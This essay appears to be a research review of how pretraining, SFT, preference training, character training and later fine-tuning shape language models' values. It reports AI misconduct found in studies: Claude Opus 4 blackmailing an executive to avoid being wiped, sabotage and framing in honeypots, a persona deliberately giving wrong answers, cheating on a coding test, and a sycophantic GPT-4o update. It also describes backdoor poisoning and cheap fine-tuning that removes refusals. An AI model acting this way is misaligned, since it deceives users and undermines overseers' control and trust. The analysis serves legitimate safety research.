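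They suspected that the data was responsible, because the preferred and rejected responses in these collections seldom differ in values. Suppose two responses to a question about the minimum wage are both neutral, and raters prefer the clearer one. Training on that pair teaches the model to be clearer without pushing it toward either side of the issue. They measured the distance between the stances of the two responses in each pair and found that it was very small for most pairs in both collections.

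To test this explanation, they built a data set with a deliberate value gap. For each of 9,453 prompts, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it. They always labeled the supporting response as preferred in one version of the experiment and the opposing response as preferred in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had gone through SFT on WildChat.

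| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change action | support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change action | oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
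| Death penalty | oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

Preference training with DPO could clearly change the model's opinions. The rise of 0.90 on abortion means the model went from opposing abortion in at most a tenth of its answers to opposing it in nearly all of them. PPO hardly changed the model's opinions, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. When they weakened the penalty, PPO produced larger shifts.

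They also describe DPO as amplifying opinions the model already leans towards and moving it only part of the way towards others. This fits the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.56 in one version, while its probability of opposing it rose by only 0.16 in the other. It doesn't fit the Llama model on abortion, climate change or the death penalty, where DPO moved it further towards opposition than towards support.

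For DPO, the contrast in the data predicted the effect, but the length of training did not. Training on UltraFeedback took about 5,700 updates and moved no stance on immigration by more than 0.12. Training on the data with a value gap, with the same batch size and learning rate, took about 890 updates and moved the preferred stance by about 0.5.

The other two algorithms, PPO and SimPO, don't show this pattern. If the UltraFeedback figures come from the same Llama model, as they appear to, both raised support for immigration and climate action at least as much with the ordinary pairs as with the contrasting ones. The ordinary runs were longer, which may have made some difference. DPO's learning rate was also twenty times that of PPO and SimPO, and SFT's was forty times theirs. The team followed recommended settings for each method, which makes the comparison realistic, but some of the apparent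 differences between algorithms, or between SFT and preference training, could come from the size of the updates.

These results may not extend to values in general. The test covers only what a model says about public controversies, not what it does. Even stated opinions can be hard to classify. When the team used DPO to train the Llama model to oppose racism, its measured probability of opposing racism rose by 0.15, but its measured probability of "supporting" it rose by 0.18. GPT-4o probably misclassified some responses because it is unclear what supporting a topic like racism means. The study also used only small models and did not test RLVR or changes to pretraining.

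### Gemini with and without its later stages

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) describes a similar comparison on much larger models, including the effects of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining on Gemini's own SFT data. They then compared the resulting models with the production models, which had also gone through the later stages.

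The tests measured behaviour as well as stated opinions. Some presented a dilemma and recorded how often the model made the wrong decision. Others measured unsafe responses to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. In a coding test, the model had to speed up an algorithm, timed by a script it wasn't allowed to edit, and an automated rater recorded how often the model cheated. The researchers also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and looked for unwanted behaviour in the responses and the reasoning before them.

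The scores of the models with only SFT and the production models were "remarkably similar" across these tests, though the researchers had expected them to differ. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from the combination of pretraining and SFT, but warned that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

These results fit poorly with the dominant-optimisation view, particularly the result on cheating. If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks teaches a model to pursue the score by any means, the production models should have cheated more. Leaving out the later stages made little difference here, however much compute they used.

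The result is weaker because Gemini's SFT data includes rollouts, so SFT and reinforcement learning are not fully separate. If some of the rollouts came from an earlier model that had gone through reinforcement learning, SFT could pass on habits that reinforcement learning had created, and those habits would look like effects of SFT. The comparison rules out a large additional effect of Gemini's last round of reinforcement learning on these tests, but earlier rounds could still have had an effect through the SFT data.

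It is also hard to trace the behaviour to particular SFT examples. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that filtering out examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The team examined traits including blackmail in a contrived scenario and expressions of negative emotion. A stage can evidently have a large influence on values without its developers knowing which of its data is responsible.

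### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

These comparisons treat pretraining as fixed, so they can't separate its influence from SFT's. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems in the pretraining data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

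The team wanted to know whether models become misaligned partly because they have read so much about misaligned AI. Their test has 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, a model designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. For each of 2,671 questions, which Claude had based on articles and similar sources, the team generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. These included news stories, research papers and science fiction, some showing the AI choosing well and others showing it choosing badly. The team generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, so those questions test whether the effect carries over to situations the documents weren't written to cover.

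The table shows how often the base models picked the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in training | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training tokens, and therefore about 1% of the compute, because pretraining uses roughly the same compute for every token. Although both sets of documents had the same share, those about aligned AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions by 36 percentage points, while those about misaligned AI raised it by 6 points and made no difference on the textbook questions. The documents about misaligned AI may have had less effect because ordinary web text already contains many stories about dangerous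 AI. The documents about aligned AI also tended to show the AI considering the bad option and explain why it chose otherwise.

The team then gave all four models the same post-training: SFT on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The benefit of the added documents therefore persisted through SFT and DPO.

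The harm from documents about misaligned AI did not persist. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They consider the mechanism poorly understood, which seems right. It's also hard to exclude chance with only one training run per condition.

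Tice and colleagues' post-training was also a fairly weak test of whether the benefit would last. Its safety examples concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, not AIs that deceive their developers or seek power. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training seldom changes a model's opinions when the responses being compared express the same ones. The benefit may likewise have lasted because nothing in post-training opposed it. Tice and colleagues did not try RLVR, which could reward some of the behaviour that the documents discourage.

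They also varied when they introduced the documents. In one version, they added documents about aligned AI only after midtraining, in the last 1% of base-model training, using about 500 million tokens mixed with an equal amount of midtraining data. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. The late version used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so most of the benefit didn't depend on a large share of training. Before post-training, the late version had the larger effect.

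A developer could thus train an existing model on such documents without repeating pretraining. But in the test, the model only chooses between two written options, which is far simpler than carrying out a long task with tools. The team based the test on discussions of AI safety and wrote the documents about the same kinds of situations. Results on the textbook questions show that the models didn't merely memorise answers to particular questions, but the textbook questions still concern familiar problems such as deception and shutdown. A model could learn what a good AI is supposed to choose in these dilemmas without acting that way in practice.

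### The same reflections at different times

Bhatia and colleagues set pretraining aside but cited an early attempt to measure its contribution, a post by Minder, Moskvoretskii, Singhal and colleagues (2026) titled *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. The post reported that moral commentary in pretraining made small models harder to jailbreak, or trick into complying with harmful requests. Readers pointed out that the difference between adding the commentary from the start and adding it late was within the error bars. Minder and colleagues agreed that the evidence was weak and later replaced the post with a full paper.

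In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They wrote a constitution, a document setting out how the assistant should think and behave, and had a larger model use it to write short first-person reflections on ordinary pretraining documents. After a passage about a financial scam, for example, the assistant might comment on honesty and cite the relevant article of the constitution. A special marker before each reflection identifies it as the assistant's words. The reflections average 53 tokens and appear in about a tenth of the documents, so they add only 0.55% to the training tokens.

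One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another only during midtraining, and a third during both. Two comparison models were trained on no reflections, and one of them also learned nothing from harmful documents. All five then received the same SFT on 300,000 conversations whose responses were in the assistant's reflective style.

The comparison between early and late reflections isolates timing unusually well because both models were trained to predict the same tokens. The late model also had to process the surrounding documents again as context for the reflections, so if anything it used more compute.

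The team tested values with dilemmas that their training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so that patients keep access to the drug. The team used the model's choices across many dilemmas to rank 16 values and to count how often it chose a risky action such as deception.

The models trained on reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while all the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The model with early reflections also did about 19 percentage points better at avoiding risky choices than the one with late reflections, which did no better than ordinary pretraining. On jailbreaks, however, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones, so the readers who doubted the original comparison were right about the measure it used.

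Three further results from these experiments suggest that the amount of training matters less than its content and what comes after it.

When the team rewrote the reflections in the third person or replaced them with summaries, models scored close to ordinary ones on a test of following the constitution. These variations are a useful control because the models were still trained on extra text about the same documents, though the team ran them only on models with 1.7 billion parameters. The extra text made little difference to scores when it didn't show the assistant expressing values of its own.

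The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on SFT, appearing only when the SFT responses matched the persona in the reflections. Early reflections gave no such advantage when the team kept the original responses from the source data sets. Because the influence of a small part of pretraining depended on a small later stage, it is hard to say how much of the final result is due to either.

Varying the proportion of safety examples in SFT from 0% to 60% made little difference to the models' results on the dilemmas, and the models with early reflections did better at every proportion. Resistance to jailbreaks improved with more safety examples, but most of the gain came from the first 5%.

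Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training controls which persona the assistant becomes but can't install values that the model did not learn in pretraining. This is compatible with the large shifts in opinion that Bhatia and colleagues produced with SFT and DPO. Ordinary web text contains arguments for and against immigration, so Bhatia's models had already learned both positions, and post-training only had to favour one. But Minder's conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because the SFT safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests and the team didn't try using SFT to teach the trade-offs in the dilemmas directly.

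The team tested whether the values survive further training. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model did worse on the value tests, but the models with early reflections kept their lead. Resistance to one set of jailbreaks fell much more. The attacks' success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections offered no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data restored both the value scores and the jailbreak resistance. The team leaves open whether the persona would survive reinforcement learning.

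On timing, these results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who got most of their benefit from documents added at the end. The difference may lie in how closely the training resembled the test. Tice and colleagues trained on stories in which AIs face problems much like those in the test questions. The reflections comment on ordinary web pages, so the model has to apply them to different situations. Late training may be enough for behaviour that the data shows directly, while broader values may need to develop alongside the rest of what the model learns. This would also explain why late reflections helped with jailbreaks, which SFT covered directly, but not with the dilemmas. This explanation is a guess, because the two teams used different models, data and tests.

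### Share against number of documents

The experiments with reflections also show that a similar share of training can have different effects. The team annotated about a tenth of the documents at both scales, so the reflections' share of training hardly changed. Compared with ordinary pretraining, early reflections reduced risky choices by about 2 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and by about 18 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The larger model was more capable and had read roughly five times as many reflections, and the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

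One could test more systematically whether compute share measures influence by varying the length of each stage and measuring the finished models' values. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) varied stage lengths across more than 100 models of up to 4 billion parameters, but measured reasoning and language modelling, not values. In every stage, adding compute brought diminishing gains and sometimes made performance worse. For example, repeating the SFT data up to about eight times improved performance on mathematics, but performance on other reasoning tasks peaked after two to four passes. A similar study of values would take a lot of compute, since each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

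The most direct test of whether share matters concerns backdoors, a much narrower kind of behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger sets it off. An attacker can create a backdoor by slipping malicious documents into a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant across models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and data sets from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data.

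The largest data set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the same number of documents made up a share about one forty-third as large. The models also grew, so the compute for the whole run rose by a factor of more than 900. If a behaviour's strength depended on its share of training, the attack should have become far harder, but it did not. This is good evidence against any general rule that a small share means a small influence.

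The backdoor result is weaker evidence that a fixed number of documents could give a model broad values, because a trigger works best if it almost never appears in the rest of the data. The model can then learn what follows the trigger from the malicious documents alone, and a larger corpus adds almost nothing that contradicts them. Even the elasticity theorem, which weights each data set by its size, needn't predict a different result, since the other data has almost no text in the branch of the tree that follows the trigger.

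Honesty, unlike a backdoor trigger, comes up throughout the training data. People tell the truth or lie in novels, arguments, advertisements and apologies, and a larger corpus contains more of these. If all this text weakens the effect of documents about an honest assistant, the number of those documents may have to grow with the corpus. A backdoor also needs only one link between a trigger and a response, whereas an honest model has to recognise many different situations in which it could deceive someone.

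But a broad value might need fewer documents than this suggests. Under the persona selection model, the documents would only have to connect the assistant with an honest character that the model has already learned. An experiment that kept the number of documents about aligned AI fixed while increasing the size of the model and the rest of its training data would help decide between these possibilities. Tice and colleagues list this among their open questions.

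## What character training achieves with a small budget

AI companies have trained models to have particular characters since at least 2024, but at first they published no method that outsiders could repeat. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version, with code, data and trained models, in *Open Character Training* (2025).

They started from three small models that already worked as assistants, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and trained a separate version of each for 11 characters. Most of the characters, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones, mainly concern manner. Three have more to do with values. The "loving" assistant cares about all living beings, the "flourishing" one tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in apparently helpful advice.

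### The open recipe

The constitution in this recipe is a list of about ten statements that a person writes in the assistant's voice. The humorous constitution, for example, includes a statement that the assistant isn't afraid to tease people gently.

The next step is distillation. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and answers a set of prompts in character. The student, the model in training, answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Because the training data leaves out the constitution, the student learns to answer in character without being told to. The prompts are those of the LIMA data set plus new ones that give the assistant a chance to express each statement in the constitution. This step uses about 6 million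 tokens per character.

The student then writes the data for the last step, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection. It answers ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, such as by writing a letter to its earlier self or an encyclopedia entry about its beliefs. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The student can see the constitution while it writes, but the team removes the constitution before training. The team then runs one pass of SFT on these 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens. The aim is to teach details of the character that ten statements can't cover.

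### The cost

Maiya and colleagues don't report compute or the length of their base models' pretraining, so the compute share has to be estimated. Suppose that pretraining took 6 trillion tokens, as it did for the largest Olmo 3 model. For a model with N parameters, the usual approximations give

pretraining = 6 × N × 6 × 10¹² = 3.6 × 10¹³ N operations

DPO = 8 × N × 6 × 10⁶ = 4.8 × 10⁷ N operations

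SFT = 6 × N × 8 × 10⁶ = 4.8 × 10⁷ N operations

DPO takes two extra operations per parameter for each token because it also runs a reference copy of the model. If the student generated all 14 million tokens itself, that would add 2.8 × 10⁷ N operations. Character training would then take about 1.2 × 10⁸ N operations, or 0.0003% of pretraining compute.

The estimate assumes a single pass through the preference data. It also leaves out the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, which came from a larger model. Even if generating them took ten times as much compute as everything the estimate counts, the share would stay below 0.004%. Two bigger omissions are the training of the teacher and the early versions of each character, which the team used to refine the constitutions.

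The same recipe produced both the loving assistant and the malicious one, using practically the same share of compute. Only the constitutions and the data made from them differed.

### How far the character changes

Models' descriptions of their own personalities often match their behaviour poorly, so Maiya and colleagues measured preferences indirectly. They gave a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which, then answer a real user's message. GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the model had chosen. From 25,000 such answers, the team calculated a rating for each trait, much as chess ratings are calculated from games.

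The loving constitution made the models choose gentle traits more often and arrogant ones less often, while the misaligned constitution made them more argumentative. The constitutions list only desired traits, so the drop in opposing traits suggests that training affected the character as a whole, as the persona selection model predicts. The three models also became more alike. The average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 (1 means identical rankings).

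Another test checked whether models kept their character when told to drop it. The team added requests to 500 new prompts, for example asking the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters had written each answer. Models given their character only through a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations as it writes, worked well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. On average, the trained characters were the most robust.

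The researchers also had the original model, before character training, answer a question, then prompted the trained model with "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly, was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained only with distillation, and between 0.86 and 0.95 after introspection. Introspection helped, but it also more than doubled the training data. The researchers didn't try adding 8 million more tokens of distillation data instead, so the gain could be partly due to the extra training.

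Most of these tests measure style. In the paper's example, a user asks where to buy steroids. The sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic versions of Llama all decline, each in its own style. The original Llama also declines, so on that request the training changed only the style of the refusal.

Tests of general ability give better evidence that the model's conduct changed. The misaligned Llama's score fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 59.2% to 41.9% on ARC Challenge, a science test. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers may be deliberate, because the constitution calls for plausible advice that misleads people. If so, training on a persona changed the content of the model's answers as well as their tone.

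They report that the other two characters they tested for ability, loving and flourishing, lost little. Most results support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with the flourishing one, even though the flourishing character is meant to be candid. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose by more than ten points with both. A small amount of character training can evidently have unintended effects.

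All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that using models as judges may make the evaluation circular. GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the preferred answers and judged which traits the students expressed. None of the tests gave a model a reason to abandon its character, such as a goal it could reach only by lying.

### Larger models

The blogger mo, in *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?*, repeated the recipe with the sycophantic character on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger model changed less. Its trait ranking after training correlated at 0.70 with its original ranking, compared with 0.42 for the smaller model. When asked about a flat Earth, the smaller model agreed with the user, while the larger one praised the user's curiosity but still explained that the Earth is round.

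This was a small experiment with one character and 2,000 comparisons, so each trait came up only about 28 times, and the two models came from different Llama releases. But the result raises the possibility that a budget large enough to shape an 8-billion-parameter model's character would leave a frontier model's mostly unchanged.

mo also trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward model that had learned from the same kind of preference data. Its trait ranking then had almost no relation to the original, with a correlation of 0.14, which looks like a deeper transformation. In practice its answers had become short and repetitive, and the blogger concluded that the reward model had learned to recognise a style. A large shift in the ratings can therefore come from a shallow imitation of the character.

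### Choices under pressure

Anthropic has published results that come closer to measuring values, from tests called honeypots, which are fictional situations designed to elicit misbehavior. In one, a model handling a company's email reads messages showing that an executive is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several data sets and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

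| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

In every example in the first data set, the assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the test, but training on these examples hardly helped. Adding an explanation of why the assistant resisted made the data far more effective. In the advice data, which was the least like the test, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and Claude offered advice without facing any temptation itself. Claude then rewrote each response to fit its constitution better, and without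 that rewrite nearly all of the benefit disappeared.

Training on 3 million tokens of advice reduced misbehaviour much more than training on 30 million tokens of the plainer data. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, so it is less likely to have simply learned to pass the honeypots. Increasing the amount of data from 30 to 85 million tokens without changing its kind also reduced the misbehaviour rate, from 3% to 1%.

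The character also depended on training that came before these 3 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through Anthropic's alignment training and could write and revise the advice. The experiment therefore measures the influence of a small addition to a model that already behaved well in most situations.

Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that the misbehaviour came mainly from a gap in safety training, rather than from some reward in post-training that encouraged it, as they had suspected. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools, and when the model was given tools and a dramatic situation, it reverted to behaving like the AIs in its pretraining text. When they ran a scaled-down version of the alignment training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off, so more of the same training would probably not have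 closed the gap.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These texts were much like the documents that Tice and colleagues used. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, not success at maths or code.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no released Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. This is weak evidence about Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained both on scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5. Later models' training data may also have included descriptions of the blackmail scenario, which Anthropic published in 2025. A honeypot tests only one decision in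 a short scenario, so a perfect score doesn't establish how a model would behave over hours of work with tools.

### What developers say about their own practice

Developers have described character training in much more detail than they have measured it. Lambert says in *Lecture 13* of his course that Anthropic made character training a separate part of post-training with Claude 3. Amanda Askell of Anthropic has explained that, at the time, she wrote descriptions of traits. Claude then generated messages that users might send on a relevant subject, wrote several responses to each, and ranked the responses by how well they fitted the trait. The process needed no human preference data.

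Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) replaces an earlier list of principles with an explanation of how Claude should behave and why. Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times that of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data, including conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses. The company expects explanations to generalise better than bare rules, and Kutasov and colleagues' results support this, at least for the honeypots.

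In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't give the amount of data or compute involved, and it warns of a gap between its intentions and Claude's behaviour. Outsiders have one sign that the training affected the model. In late 2025, a user got Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages of an earlier version of the document, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. But a model can recite a document without acting on it. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models that remembered more of the constitution also did better on the blackmail test, but those models had generally trained on more documents too, so memory may not have been the cause.

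Lambert describes Anthropic's original constitution as an ingredient of training and OpenAI's Model Spec as a statement of the intended result. Anyone can compare a model with the Model Spec and call a difference a bug, but they can't do this with the constitution if it doesn't specify the result. He thinks the two approaches are converging. He also warns that a specification is useful only to the extent that a company works to make its model follow it, and that outsiders can't see how much work the company does.

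### When a reward changes a model's manner

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, even though the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec. The update it describes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

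A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose a user presents a bad business plan. The main reward gives a frank response 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.7. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has the rest, the frank response leads by

(1 − w) × 0.1 − w × 0.3 = 0.1 − 0.4w

Training favours frankness at a weight of 0.2 and flattery at 0.3, even though both runs could use the same number of updates and the same amount of compute.

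OpenAI hasn't published the actual reward weights, the amount of training or a comparison with the new reward left out. It calls its explanation an early assessment and also mentions changes to memory and to the age of the data. The episode therefore can't isolate the influence of the thumbs-up reward, but it does show that a routine update can visibly change a model's manner. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and its tests before release, including a trial with a small number of users, had looked good.

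OpenAI investigated a harmless verbal habit in more depth in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and after the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. The investigation led to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word at almost 80 times the rate of other responses.

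OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI examined, that reward tended to score responses that mentioned creatures higher than other responses to the same problems. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself because some of the model's responses became SFT data.

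The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed an even stronger preference for goblins. A reward in one model's reinforcement learning had apparently influenced the next model through SFT data, as may also have happened with Gemini. A preference for goblins isn't a value, and it may spread more easily than one, but a habit of flattering users or overstating success could spread the same way.

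### What practitioners think

Lambert, who has worked on open post-training for years, writes in *Opening the black box of character training* (2025) that character is easy to imprint on a model. He thinks the main obstacle is making the data match the developer's intentions, rather than a small budget, because data meant to enforce a personality can easily go wrong in unexpected ways. He also finds that some models, such as Qwen, have more rigid personalities than others, which fits Qwen's lower scores in the "Tell me more" test.

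In a March 2025 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert called elicitation "the simplest way to understand post-training", which emphasizes bringing out what a model can already do. More recently, in *Q&A 3* of his course, he described SFT as the foundation and reinforcement learning as the stage where a model goes on to learn much more, especially on harder problems. He added that developers can still make great models mostly with SFT, and that larger models tend to need less SFT data. The last point seems to conflict with mo's finding that the larger model was harder to change. But Lambert is talking mainly about skills, and a model that learns a skill from fewer examples could still keep its existing character.

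He considers character training largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026. He also suspects that, in a great model, all work on data will turn into character training, because every small trade-off influences how the model sees itself and the world. If he is right, a developer can't calculate character training's share of compute by adding up only the runs labelled as such, because the coding examples, the maths solutions and the choice of which to reward would also count.

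## What it shows that brief fine-tuning can remove safety training

Fine-tuning a finished model adds one more stage to its training. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. The added stage usually takes a tiny amount of compute compared with the earlier training, so it is a good test of whether a small share of compute means a small influence.

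Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested the effect of brief fine-tuning on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small chat version of Llama 2. They gave the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The team reports that developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request. With 100 examples, the share of its answers that received the worst score rose from 1.8% to 91.8%.

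The team also tried data with no explicitly harmful content, and tried mixing examples of refusals into each data set. The table shows the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that got the worst score.

| Fine-tuning data | No safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 added) |
| 10 examples meant to weaken refusals, none explicitly harmful | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 added) |
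| Alpaca (general instructions) | 31.8% | 22.1% (1,000 added) |

The last row matters for developers with no bad intentions, because nobody designed Alpaca to affect refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with keeping it harmless. More passes over harmless data did not necessarily weaken refusals further. Adding safety examples helped in every case but never restored the original level of safety. With Alpaca, 1,000 safety examples worked no better than 500.

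### Defences since 2023

Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences. For open-weight models, the defence has to be in the weights before release, because the developer has no control afterwards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested 21 such models in *TamperBench* (2026). The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and other researchers had hardened five of them against tampering. The team subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering and looked for the most damaging version of each. To exclude models too damaged to be useful, they counted only versions that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

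Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter counterparts, so size alone doesn't seem to protect them.

The comparison between base and post-trained models is more relevant to persistence. Post-training left little resistance to tampering in either the Qwen3 or the Llama 3 family. After malicious tampering, the post-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 0.76 for harmfulness, compared with 0.84 for its base model. The post-trained Llama 3 models usually scored slightly higher than their base models, apparently because they wrote better answers to harmful requests.

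Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood full-strength tampering. One of the hardened models had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the original's, but it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original. Defences did better against a weaker attack. One reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 in one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in another. Hossain and colleagues also note that researchers who propose new defences often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but when other researchers test them, the best withstand several hundred.

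Developers of open-weight models seldom report testing them against hostile fine-tuning before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only known case among frontier open-weight models.

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has more options because it can add its own objective to the training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses eight fixed safety examples throughout the customer's training run. The method keeps the model's prediction for the first token close to the original model's and trains the model to complete the whole refusal. It reduced the rate of successful attacks by 72 percentage points on average and beat five other defences, while the model wrongly refused only 2.7% of harmless requests in a standard test. These are the developers' own results, and earlier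 defences did worse when other people tested them.

If the result holds up, eight examples can preserve refusals that much larger safety training could not preserve by itself. The provider would have to keep using them while training on the customer's data weakens those refusals, so the timing of the examples probably matters more than their number.

### Why refusals are so easy to remove

A safety-trained model usually refuses in the first few words of its response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training changes little else. They took harmful answers y to requests x and, at each token position t, measured how far the safety-trained model's predictions diverged from the base model's:

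D_t = KL(trained model's next token ‖ base model's next token), given x and y₁ … y_{t−1}

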